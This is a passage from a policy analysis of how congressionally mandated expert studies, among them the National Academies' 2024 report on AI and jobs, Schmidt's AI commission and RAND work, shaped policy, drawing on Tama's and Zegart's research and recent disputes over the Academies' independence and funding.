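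The interim report would have to estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of about a thousand industries, the most detailed level of the government's classification. The commission would also state its confidence in the estimates, which would probably be low for most industries. The Academies' committee had nearly four years between the law and the release of its report, and it did not offer such an estimate even for the economy as a whole.

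The final report is a more sensible assignment. It would contain legislative proposals on AI education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and competitiveness. The secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of it, which is a weak response requirement. Unlike Schmidt's AI commission, this one could also issue subpoenas.

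The commission would, however, be more secretive, because the bill exempts it from the open-records and open-meetings laws that EPIC used against Schmidt's commission. But the bill bars congressional leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work. If leaders read that strictly, they could not appoint executives like those who sat on Schmidt's commission.

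The sponsors' stated reasons for the new commission would apply almost as well to the old study. In *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, Warner asked for "clear-eyed analysis and practical, bipartisan solutions", and Rounds said the commission would help keep the United States ahead of its competitors. In a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026), Jacobs said that young people were terrified AI would take their jobs, and that Congress needed to know whether they were right and "how and when AI will reshape the labor market". Congress had put much the same question to the Academies in Section 5105. The senators' announcement didn't mention the Academies' answer, though it quoted Brynjolfsson, who had co-chaired the study. He endorsed the commission as a source of an "essential roadmap".

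Brynjolfsson's support makes some sense because the Academies' committee had described the problem but avoided choosing policies, especially on taxes and unemployment insurance. Obernolte wanted "clear, actionable recommendations", and a commission that includes legislators can bargain over those in a way that a panel of economists can't. The sponsors could have made that case by citing the study as a starting point. They didn't mention it, which suggests that they either didn't know about it or thought a 2024 report on AI was too outdated to cite.

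In late July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) still described the commission as legislation he had introduced. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it had become law the day the senators introduced it, the final report would have been due in April 2027.

Private groups haven't waited to start their own work. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to spend a year writing policy playbooks for several possible futures. Two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, host it. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to Schmidt's commission, formed a task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The task force published 19 recommendations on December 2, 2026,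 some of them on labor data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). NVIDIA has an interest in the adoption of AI, which is a reason for some caution about the task force's optimism.

### The findings two years later

AI progress has dated the study's descriptions of the technology more than the rest of it. In 2024 the committee was impressed that a model could pass a high school Advanced Placement math exam and beat most people on the law school admission test. By 2026 AI agents were doing long software projects with little help, and the drafters of the Great American AI Act told officials to avoid tests that AI would soon get top scores on.

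The committee's description of adoption is also out of date. It called the use of recent AI at work "nascent". In the statement accompanying the commission bill, the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, said its research showed that nearly half of American workers were using AI in their jobs. That figure doesn't measure how much they use it, but such use is no longer rare.

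The general replacement scenario now deserves more weight than the committee gave it. One of the committee's three reasons for thinking it unlikely was AI's limitations, which have since shrunk. Another was that new kinds of work would appear, but that helps workers only if they can do the new work better or more cheaply than AI. Only the third reason, the aging population, is unaffected by AI progress.

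The committee's main judgment about jobs has held up so far. Experts in Roll Call's July 2026 report thought the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work, not mass unemployment. The news site MeriTalk (2026) cited projections that about 100 million jobs, more than half of all jobs in the country, would be lost, with fast-food workers, accountants and truck drivers among the hardest hit. The Academies' committee had expected office work to change well before physical work because robots were improving more slowly than language models. It would probably have put these projections among the "highly speculative forecasts" it criticized.

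The call for faster tracking has held up best because it didn't depend on a guess about what AI could do. It also applies to the study itself. Congress scheduled regular updates of the fuel economy study, where the technology changed slowly, but ordered only one report on AI and jobs, a subject that changed greatly before the report came out. The Academies have quicker formats, and in 2026 they used a rapid consultation for AI and cybersecurity. A rapid consultation answers a narrow question in a short document, so it couldn't cover the whole American workforce, but yearly consultations could have updated the chapter on what AI can do while the slower work on wages and training continued.

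## When recommendations were adopted and when they were ignored

Congress helped order all eight studies, but other bodies could usually act on them too. The table gives the years between each study's release and the main change that matched its advice, whether or not the study caused that change.

| Study | Who ordered it | Who could act | Duty to respond | Years to change | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
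|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1996 | Congress, by statute | White House, Commerce Department | None | 2.3 for 56-bit exports, 3.6 for the final rules | Government met the advice, then went beyond it | A House bill with 257 co-sponsors |
| Fuel economy, 2002 | Congress, in a conference report | NHTSA for trucks, Congress for cars | None | 4.7 for trucks, 6.4 for cars | New design for the standards | Oil prices |
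| Polygraph, 2003 | Energy Department, after a senator's proposal | Secretary of Energy | Yes, in writing new rules | 4 | End of most routine screening | Protests by laboratory staff and senators |
| Navy fleet, 2016–17 | Congress, by statute | The Navy, with money from Congress | None | About 4, for a frigate | A partial match, since canceled | The Navy's own plans |
| AI in the Pentagon, 2019 | The Pentagon's AI office, under a statute | Deputy secretary of defense, Congress | None | 1 | Stronger AI office, mostly by other means | The AI commission |
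| AI commission, 2019–21 | Congress, by statute | Congress, the president | Only for the final report | Under 1, for interim advice | More than 19 recommendations in one law | Worry about China in both parties |
| GPS interference, 2022 | Congress, by statute | FCC | None | No change | Both sides quoted it | Positions fixed by 2020 |
| AI and jobs, 2024 | Congress, by statute | Congress, statistical agencies | None | No law by December 2026 | Similar ideas in several bills | The White House's AI Action Plan |

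How quickly policy changed after a study was a poor guide to the study's influence. The fuel economy study took the longest to produce a matching change, but its influence is the best documented. The legal force of the mandate did not matter much either. A footnote in the Federal Register (2009) traces the fuel economy study to a conference report, the explanatory document that accompanies a bill. The GPS study was required by a full section of statute and did not change policy.

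### Five conditions and their exceptions

The eight cases differ in too many ways to prove much about why advice is adopted. But five conditions recur often enough to be worth checking: a decision somebody had to make anyway, a decision-maker who wanted the answer, legislative text ready to use, people who kept arguing for the advice, and a legal duty to respond.

The first explains much of what happened with fuel economy. Once the freeze on truck standards ended in December 2001, NHTSA had to set new standards and justify them. By February 7, 2002, it was asking the public for ideas on reforming the program. In April 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had the power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, and six weeks later President Bush told several agencies to start work on rules. By the time Congress passed its fuel economy law that December, regulators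 had already begun to settle the issue.

Schmidt's AI commission used the annual defense bill in much the same way. The GPS committee had no such date to work toward, because the FCC had already made its decision and had no deadline to reconsider it. But a pending decision doesn't guarantee that a study will influence it. The Navy had to set a new ship goal in 2016, and it started calculating it before any of the three fleet studies was finished.

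Adoption also depends on whether the person with the power to act wants help. In its 2006 rule, NHTSA explained that it could not raise truck standards much further without changing their structure. The study committee had offered the agency a way to solve this problem. NHTSA later asked Congress for permission to restructure the car standards before trying to raise them, according to the Federal Register. The polygraph study had little visible effect until Senator Domenici objected and a deputy secretary took over the question.

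RAND concluded that its client's office needed more power. The client strongly supported this conclusion but could not grant himself that power. The GPS study went to the Defense Department, which could only use it to argue its case.

Draft legislative text helps when Congress has to act. The AI commission supplied it, but the committee on AI and jobs didn't. It matters much less when an agency can act by rule. Nobody drafted a statute for the encryption committee, but the Commerce Department could act on its recommendations without one.

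The evidence that advocacy helps get recommendations adopted is fairly weak. Most of the AI commission's documented successes came while it still existed, before Schmidt began paying for a successor to promote its ideas.

Only the polygraph study came with a legal duty to respond from the start. According to the Department of Energy, the law also anticipated that the Secretary would certify to the defense committees that the new rule was fully in effect. The department could still propose to change nothing, but it had to do so in a dated public document that Domenici could attack. The Clinton administration responded to the encryption committee without any such duty, probably because it expected Congress and the software industry to use the report against it.

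### Tama's 51 commissions

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), a book chapter by Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, is the best available check on these conditions. It covers all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. Tama defines a commission as a temporary advisory panel, created by Congress or the executive branch, with at least one private citizen and no more than four years to report. Schmidt's commission would clearly qualify. The Academies' committees, RAND and the Navy's analysts are a different sort of body, so Tama's results apply to them only loosely.

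Tama measured commissions' impact in two ways. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and government officials, and asked people to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (no impact) to 5 (very large impact). He also checked whether the government had adopted each panel's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply, gives a median score of 2.95, just below the midpoint of the scale. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces that reported in 1992 scored lowest, at 1.33.

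Panels did better if they followed a crisis, had a narrow mandate, or were created by the executive branch rather than Congress. Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (*The Wilson Quarterly*, 2011) argues that interest groups and officials protecting their authority can block change in Washington in normal times, but a crisis weakens them for a while. Politicians under pressure to act can then agree on a bipartisan panel's proposal, especially a unanimous one, without appearing to give in to the other side. Congress tends to miss this opportunity because it takes so long to pass a law and appoint members. It had nevertheless created 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011.

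Tama's best evidence that a commission can produce reform when a crisis alone does not is the post of director of national intelligence. The idea dated back at least to a 1971 report, but Congress had still not adopted it nearly three years after the September 11 attacks, and President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed it at first. The 9/11 Commission endorsed it in July 2004, and Congress created the post that year. But Congress removed much of the power over budgets and staff that the commission had wanted the director to have, as often happens with reforms of this kind.

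The advantage of executive panels is harder to interpret, because an official who creates a panel may already know what he wants it to recommend. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, opposed keeping American troops in Lebanon and sponsored the commission whose criticism of that policy hastened their withdrawal. By the definitions used here, such a panel scores well on adoption, but its influence is uncertain because it may mostly have given a powerful official a better argument for what he already wanted.

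Schmidt's commission does not fit Tama's findings well. Congress created it, its mandate covered the whole government, and no crisis prompted it, yet much of its interim advice was adopted. This is probably because the annual defense bill offered a regular chance to enact recommendations, even without a disaster. Tama's two-year test would also miss the redesign of the fuel economy standards, which took more than four years.

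Tama also found that political credibility mattered more than expertise, which should concern the Academies, since expertise is most of what they offer. It is probably less of a problem when the audience is a regulator such as NHTSA, which had to defend its technical assumptions in public and in court.

### How far to trust the scores

The reviewers in the roundtable admired the book, and their complaints were mostly about measurement. Loch Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, noted that some commissions' scores rested on as few as two interviews, with a median of six. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in the mid-1990s, scored 2.78. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government had adopted none of its main recommendations a year and a half later. Johnson thought Aspin-Brown had done more, through dull but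 useful changes inside the agencies. He had worked for Aspin on that commission, so he isn't neutral either.

A rough calculation supports his general point. If raters typically differ from each other by about one point, the average of six ratings has a margin of roughly 0.4 in either direction, which is larger than the 0.3 gap between the two commissions. The scores are precise enough to distinguish the 9/11 Commission from a failure, but not to rank the panels in the middle.

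Many of the raters had served on the commissions they were rating, so they may have rated them too generously. Tama replied that he had also asked the officials responsible for each subject, who would know about changes that outsiders couldn't see. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that his scores miss quiet reforms. It is a weaker answer to the concern about generous ratings, since the scores combine both groups, and it doesn't address the small sample. The response rate was a decent 79 percent, according to Tama (2013), *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*, a later and slightly longer version of the data.

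Another reviewer, Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School, noted that Tama's bar for success was "rather low", though he didn't count this as a flaw. Tama considers a commission successful if the government adopts its advice, even if the new policy has no lasting effect or a bad one. For example, he credits the 9/11 Commission with a civil liberties oversight board that a different reviewer called "virtually invisible" eight years later. He uses this standard because commissions have usually disbanded by then and can't control what agencies do. That is fair to the commissioners, but a legislator deciding whether to order another study would presumably want to know whether the new policy improved anything.

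Tama also sometimes defines influence quite broadly. He counts the Iraq Study Group as a success, although President Bush rejected its main proposals in 2006, because Barack Obama's campaign based its plan for ending the Iraq War on them. Campaign officials told Tama this in interviews, so the claim is better supported than most of its kind. But it still resembles the defense that Weiss's idea of "enlightenment" offers for every ignored report.

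### Zegart's 340 recommendations

Amy Zegart reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she tracked twelve unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the September 11 attacks. Six came from prominent bipartisan commissions, three from think tanks and three from inside government. They made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies.

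By September 11, 2001, the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations and partly carried out 30. Zegart could not tell how far it had carried out seven more. The other 268, or 79 percent, had led to no action. In a blog post, *9/11*, Zegart (2007) described the 35 as mostly "study the problem more" suggestions. Yet about 84 percent of the 340 recommendations dealt with four weaknesses, including poor coordination and poor information sharing, that later investigations blamed for the failure to stop the attacks.

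Tama and Zegart disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Tama asked whether the government adopted a panel's main proposals, while Zegart asked whether agencies carried out every proposal, large or small. Most of the panels she studied also worked in the 1990s without a crisis to help them, and his theory predicts that such panels will do badly.

Zegart and Tama also stopped counting at different dates, which can change whether a recommendation counts as adopted. The Hart-Rudman Commission, one of Zegart's twelve, proposed a homeland security agency in January 2001 and got almost no attention. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman invited its chairmen to testify and wrote a bill based on the idea. In November 2002, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by law, with 180,000 employees. A count ending on September 11 would have recorded the proposal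 as a failure, but it was adopted within 22 months, inside Tama's two-year limit. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist without the commission. One aide's opinion doesn't settle that, but the commission had at least finished a proposal before the attacks.

Zegart's explanation for the failures of intelligence reform also fits the eight technology studies quite well. Organizations resist changing their routines, elected officials gain little from reorganizing agencies, and power in Washington is so divided that opponents have many places to stop a reform. The recommendations that failed or didn't last often called for moving power from one office to another, such as RAND's plan to give the Pentagon's AI office a say over the services' budgets.

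### What the counts count

Official audits can show much higher adoption rates than Zegart's count, in which 79 percent of recommendations led to nothing. GAO's *Immigration Statistics* (1998) followed up 19 recommendations from two Academy studies, published in 1985 and 1996, on how to improve the country's immigration figures. It found that 15 of the 19, also 79 percent, had been at least partly carried out. The immigration agency had asked for both studies, so they weren't congressional mandates, but three of the recommendations were addressed to Congress.

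Agencies had fully carried out three recommendations, substantially carried out five, partly carried out seven and done nothing about three. GAO left one unrated because it duplicated another. The 1985 study made 38 recommendations, but GAO looked only at the 13 that the Academy considered major.

Some of the "partly" ratings are generous too. The 1985 committee wanted Congress to affirm the importance of good immigration statistics and order a review of how the immigration agency was organized to produce them. Congress did neither, but GAO rated this as partly implemented because the agency's commissioner had issued a statement about accuracy and moved the statistics branch to another office. Another recommendation called only for officials to consider doing something, and GAO counted it as implemented because they had considered it. GAO was open about all this, and also said that it had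 not verified the agencies' accounts and had given little attention to how long anything took.

The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives a more recent count for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a contemporary of the AI commission. The Solarium Commission's former chairman and executive director signed the report.

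| Who counted | Recommendations | Fully done | At least partly done | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zegart | 340 on intelligence | 10% | 19% | Up to ten years |
| GAO | 19 on immigration statistics | 16% | 79% | 13 years for one study, 2 for the other |
| FDD | 82 on cybersecurity | 35% | 69% | Five and a half years |

The second-to-last column is the least comparable because FDD's figure includes recommendations that were only in a bill with a good chance of passing. Adding FDD's next category, "on track", which covers ideas that somebody was considering, would raise the total to 86 percent.

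FDD rated 48 percent of the recommendations as fully implemented. A year later, in October 2025, nearly a quarter of those had lost that status, mainly after the Trump administration cut staff and budgets at the government's cyber defense agency and reorganized the State Department's cyber bureau. Adopted recommendations can be reversed, so any count can change. The demotion of the Pentagon's AI office in 2025 would also lower a score for the AI commission.

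The more basic problem with all these totals is that they count an easy recommendation, such as further study, the same as one that may be much harder for an agency to accept, such as giving up part of its budget. A committee could raise its score by recommending more things that officials already planned to do. More than half of the recommendations in the study of AI and jobs are for research support, so a few ordinary science grants would make the study look very successful. The polygraph committee's central conclusion would count as a single item, even though it helped to spare thousands of people a test that didn't work.

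A better question about each change is who had to give something up for it. Glenn Hastedt, the third reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, similarly suggested sorting adopted recommendations into those about money, people and organization, and expected the organizational ones to be the hardest to carry out.

### A new agency and an old problem

*Rising Above the Gathering Storm* shows how much easier it is to create something new than to reform what already exists. Senators Jeff Bingaman, who had proposed the polygraph study, and Lamar Alexander asked the Academies in 2005 for a ranked list of things the government could do to keep the United States competitive in science. The report's proposals included an energy research agency modeled on DARPA. Congress authorized the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) in 2007, and the agency received its first substantial funding from the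 2009 economic stimulus law.

The ARPA-E case meets several of the conditions. The senators who requested the study wanted an answer, the proposal was simple enough to put in a bill, and nobody had to lose an office to make room for it. A crisis then led to funding, much as Tama would predict. The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, a news release of August 2026, says only that the agency was created "partly in response" to the study. That claim is more modest than most of its kind and probably right, since DARPA was already a popular model and energy was high on the agenda.

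That release announced a review of ARPA-E that Congress had requested in the Energy Act of 2020. The Academies had helped to invent the agency they were assessing, and the Energy Department paid for the review. The review committee found that companies with ARPA-E awards went on to get more patents and more follow-on funding than applicants the agency had turned down. Some of that gap must come from selection, because ARPA-E was trying to pick the better companies. The committee also criticized the agency's hiring, which had shifted toward people late in their careers and people from the national laboratories, and noted that most program directors had never worked at a startup.

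The study's most concrete recommendation was for Congress to raise the annual budget of SCALEUP, an ARPA-E program that helps earlier award winners get their technology to market, from about $40 million to $120 million without taking the money from the rest of the agency. Congress sets ARPA-E's budget every year, so it at least has a regular chance to act on this advice.

Panels had repeatedly criticized the management of the nuclear weapons complex, and Congress tried a different kind of mandate in the 2015 defense law that also ordered the three fleet studies. Section 3137 called for a four-and-a-half-year study by the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration. They had to track what the agency that runs the complex was doing about its problems and publish a series of reports between 2017 and 2020. According to the National Academies' *About This Study*, the purpose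 was partly to "force continued attention" to matters that others had "diagnosed many times over many years but not successfully addressed".

Study panels usually disband when they finish their reports, so having a panel return every year is a sensible response. It can report when last year's promises haven't been kept. It also costs more and takes longer than a single study, and it can't order anyone to act. Congress provided for this kind of continued follow-up, which Schmidt later paid for himself, but only until 2020.

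## How independence and the wording of the question shaped the answers

A sponsor can steer a study without editing it, by narrowing the question, influencing who answers it, withholding evidence, or relying on the authors' hope of another contract. The strictest safeguards are those the National Academies apply to the choice of authors. Safeguards on the question are the loosest, although the question limited several of the eight studies more than the authors' affiliations did.

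### Who checks the question

The Academies' outside reviewers check a report against its statement of task, not against the law that ordered the study. This keeps the committee on the sponsor's subject but doesn't help Congress if the question was badly chosen. When an FFRDC or a think tank does the study, the question is part of a contract that outsiders may never see. The Pentagon's AI office took ethics out of RAND's 2019 study, and the public knows this only because RAND mentioned it.

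Authors can challenge or go beyond the question they are given. The encryption committee made recommendations that nobody had asked for, and the GPS committee said which measure of interference it would probably have chosen if the question had been less rigid. Neither committee got into trouble for this, which suggests that authors have more freedom than they usually use.

Readers are less likely to notice a loaded question than a narrow one. The GPS committee told its readers what it had not been asked to assess. Congress told Schmidt's AI commission to advance AI, and the commission wrote hundreds of pages on how to do it. A reader could easily finish them without noticing that nobody had asked whether the government should sometimes use less AI.

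### Who picks the authors

The Academies' legal rules on authors date from 1997. In January of that year, a federal appeals court ruled that the open-meetings law for federal advisory committees covered an Academy committee that had written a guide to the care of laboratory animals. In December, Congress exempted the Academies from that law and required them to follow lighter rules on balance, conflicts of interest and disclosure instead.

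Those rules depend on the Academies' own judgment of what counts as a conflict. In a 2017 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar of conflicts of interest, and Tim Schwab of Food & Water Watch, a group opposed to genetically engineered crops, examined the Academy committee that had just reported on those crops. They found that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts that the report had not disclosed. The Academies replied that the two had used their own definition of a conflict instead of a tested policy. Both sides may be right, because the Academies' policy mainly covers current interests, so people who used to take industry money can still serve.

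The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's contracting rulebook, requires FFRDCs to be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts of interest. In 2006 Dennis Blair was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which operates FFRDCs for the Pentagon. He also sat on the board of an F-22 fighter supplier while the institute was assessing a plan to buy the plane under a multiyear contract. The institute had not enforced its own conflict rules against him. Blair resigned, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that he had broken those rules by not stepping aside but had not influenced the study.

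Think tanks have no comparable rule. Federal tax law makes them publish their returns but lets them leave out donors' names, so naming donors is mostly voluntary.

### The 2025 climate review

Congress is now investigating the Academies over a study that the government didn't order. On July 29, 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for regulating them. On August 7, the Academies announced a fast review of the evidence, which they paid for themselves and published on September 17. Federal law on balance and conflicts of interest covers committees that the Academies create under an agreement with an agency, so it probably didn't apply to this one, though the Academies still followed their own procedures.

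The review committee had 16 members. Its chair, Shirley Tilghman, said it also drew on more than 200 public comments and more than a dozen peer reviewers, according to the American Institute of Physics. The committee concluded that "even stronger evidence" now supported the 2009 finding. E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* contrasts this with the Energy Department's opposing report, written by five people the energy secretary had handpicked. Whatever its faults, the Academies' process was much less one-sided.

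James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into the National Academy of Sciences on September 3, 2025. He objected that the Academies had acted "without any apparent request" from the government (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA*, 2025). A year later, after the inquiry had collected nearly 1,500 pages of documents, he set out his case in a letter to the Academy's new president, Neil Shubin (Comer (2026)).

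Comer's best evidence concerns the people the Academy chose for the review. An internal memo had promised a committee without members who had "publicly taken strong positions" that might look political, but Comer says many members had done so. The Academy also kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of possible bias, then used her as a peer reviewer. That is defensible because reviewers comment on a report but don't help decide its conclusions, but the Academy won't release the documents that would explain its decision. Comer also quotes an email that Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, sent to a donor a week before the review began. She called the Energy Department's work "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers." McNutt didn't write the review, but she had clearly already taken a side.

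Other parts of the letter are weaker. Comer argues that the Academies had settled the answer in advance, because the press release announcing the review called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute." But his footnote cites the September 17 release, which announced the finished report. He also objects that the memo named Congress and the courts as audiences, but Congress is the audience for every mandated study.

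The Academies' lawyers have refused to hand over the minutes of three days of closed meetings and staff discussions of members' conflicts, claiming privilege and citing the First Amendment. Comer gave the Academy a deadline of September 11, 2026, and threatened a subpoena. In April the House Science Committee had begun a separate inquiry into the study and how the Academies run their committees, according to its *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study*. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders* pointed out that the leaders of that inquiry had received generous donations from the fossil fuel industry.

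Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science, compared expert advice to theater in *Science on Stage* (2000). The book covers three Academy reports on diet and health, one of which the Academy canceled before release. The Academies present a finished report in a single voice and keep the drafts, arguments and reviewers' complaints backstage, and some of the report's authority comes from that control. Opponents therefore try to make the backstage material public. Comer's demand for minutes and staff emails fits this description well.

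Secrecy also has legitimate uses. Dam thought his encryption committee could not have reached agreement in public. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust the Academies' own account of how they judged conflicts of interest, and the Academies' critics in Congress no longer trust it.

The EPA still repealed the 2009 finding, but its final rule "backed away from attacking the science of climate change", according to E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report — again*. That retreat is consistent with what the Academies' committee wanted the agency to accept, but the EPA's lawyers may have just preferred arguments that didn't rest on the work of five handpicked authors.

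### A chapter for judges

A second climate dispute has hurt the Academies more. In December 2025 they and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education body, published a reference manual for judges on scientific evidence. Republican state attorneys general complained that its climate chapter favored people suing oil companies. Early in 2026 the center removed the chapter, but the Academies kept it on their website.

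On July 19, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to look into the Academies' federal funding. On August 7 the Academies took down the climate science chapter and promised an independent review of how they produced it. The National Academy of Sciences (2026) said in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* that the review is "not about the validity of climate science". Lesley Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who are listed as the chapter's authors, deny that they wrote it to help litigants.

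Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of how scientists present climate research, made the most specific charge. In *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026), he reported that more than 40 percent of the chapter's text on attributing extreme weather came from a 2020 law review article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, is also affiliated with a law firm that represents many of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. If Pielke's comparison is right, the Academies' disclosure rules missed the chapter's most important conflict of interest because they cover only the listed authors. The manual wasn't a mandated study, but the Academies ran its conflict checks too.

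### Who controls the evidence

An agency can also shape a study by deciding what its authors see. The Academies have no power to compel evidence, so their access depends on the sponsor's goodwill or on the wording of the mandate. Congress ordered the NSA to cooperate with the encryption committee, but the polygraph committee had no such help and never got written records of the confessions that officials described. The committee gave the officials' accounts little weight, and the Energy Department then used those accounts to justify keeping some of the tests.

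Withholding evidence therefore influenced the policy more than it influenced the report. The same may be true of the GPS dispute, in which the Defense Department could keep citing its unpublished tests whatever the public report concluded.

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) get to see the data, but their readers often don't, as with RAND's closed review of the Pentagon's AI spending.

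### Contracts and threats at the Academies

The agency under review usually pays for an Academy study, which could compromise the study's independence. Committee members have some protection because they are volunteers with jobs elsewhere and lose no salary if they offend a sponsor. But the Academies' staff, who negotiate the statements of task and support the committees, depend on the contracts.

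Many of those contracts disappeared in 2025. The Academies lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000 (Zhang (2026), *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*). Chiang, writing for GeneOnline, valued the lost contracts at $40 million. The Academies also merged five program divisions into two centers, which could eliminate up to a fifth of their advisory boards (Mervis (2025)). The cuts were not the only cause of the downsizing, since the Academies had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023 (Wadman (2025), *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*).

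Spending by the National Research Council, now the Academies' operating arm, shows what this did to the studies:

| | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total spending | Down 8%, from $205 million to $189 million |
| Direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay | Down 14% |
| Money passed on to others, such as fellowships | Up 12% |
| Spending of National Science Foundation funds | Down 27% |
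| Spending of NASA funds | Down 20% |
| Spending of Energy Department funds | Up 10% |

An Academies spokesperson told Zhang that these figures don't measure canceled or new awards, because an award often pays for several years of work. If so, the full effect of the 2025 cancellations may not have appeared yet. The National Academy of Sciences still ended the year with a $3.6 million surplus, helped by a hiring freeze, more donations and almost four times as much income from members' dues.

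The threats became more direct in May 2026, when House Republicans asked the administration to consider "debarring" the Academies, which means excluding them from federal contracts and grants. After Trump's order in July, the Academies said they remained committed to "independent, objective scientific advice". They also hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) reported that the matter was still open in late September. David Robbins, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, said there that debarment becomes complicated when a president seems to have already announced the conclusion.

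It is too early to tell whether the threats have softened the Academies' advice. On August 20, a month after Trump's order, the Academies released their review of ARPA-E, which the Energy Department had paid for. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) describes the review as a strong endorsement of an agency that the administration had tried to eliminate or shrink. But an Academy report spends months in outside review, so the committee had almost certainly reached its conclusions before July.

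Randy Schekman, who chairs another Academy study, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration, and that this had not worked. Such caution would mostly affect which studies the Academies propose, so few people would notice its effects.

### RAND's donors and the 2023 executive order

RAND depends on the federal government for most of its revenue. Federal agencies provided about 71 percent of its $469.7 million in revenue in fiscal year 2025, and private companies provided less than 1 percent, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. The Pentagon's AI office, the successor to the one RAND assessed in 2019, was among the agencies that commissioned work that year.

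RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show contributions rising from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025, while contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. (The funding page lists $59.2 million in contributions because it counts them differently.) Gifts allow RAND to study questions that no client has commissioned, but donors can influence which questions it chooses.

The dispute over AI began with Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund, to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Open Philanthropy). It gave another $10.5 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required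 companies to report on their most powerful models.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND employees had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, especially for the section on safety. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation in a letter the following September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that all six recommendations in a RAND official's Senate testimony had ended up in the order. He also argued that the order protected established AI companies, which he thought had close ties to RAND.

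Some of the links Cruz drew were inaccurate. He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so there was a looser connection. The letter also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

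RAND replied that its experts had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson said Matheny had no part in writing the order. RAND also states as a general principle that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays for it.

No public evidence shows a donor dictating any of the text, and the October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Open Philanthropy didn't need to dictate, because a donor who picks a leader with similar concerns can expect to like much of the resulting work. It wrote that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, and it gave him money under its program on risks from advanced AI. RAND's critics call this buying influence, while its defenders can reply that every foundation funds people it agrees with. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the advice could be good or bad under either one.

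Cruz could trace the funding because Open Philanthropy listed its gifts online. RAND's own page names donors of $100,000 or more, including Coefficient Giving and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, but it doesn't give the amounts or show which studies they funded. The gifts also continued, with $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*) and $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

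RAND probably influenced the wording of the 2023 order more than its mandated study influenced the 2021 defense law. RAND had no mandate or published statement of task for its work on the order. The order was also less durable than the law, since President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Did blunt reports fare worse?

| Study | Who paid | What the payer didn't want to hear | Limit set beforehand |
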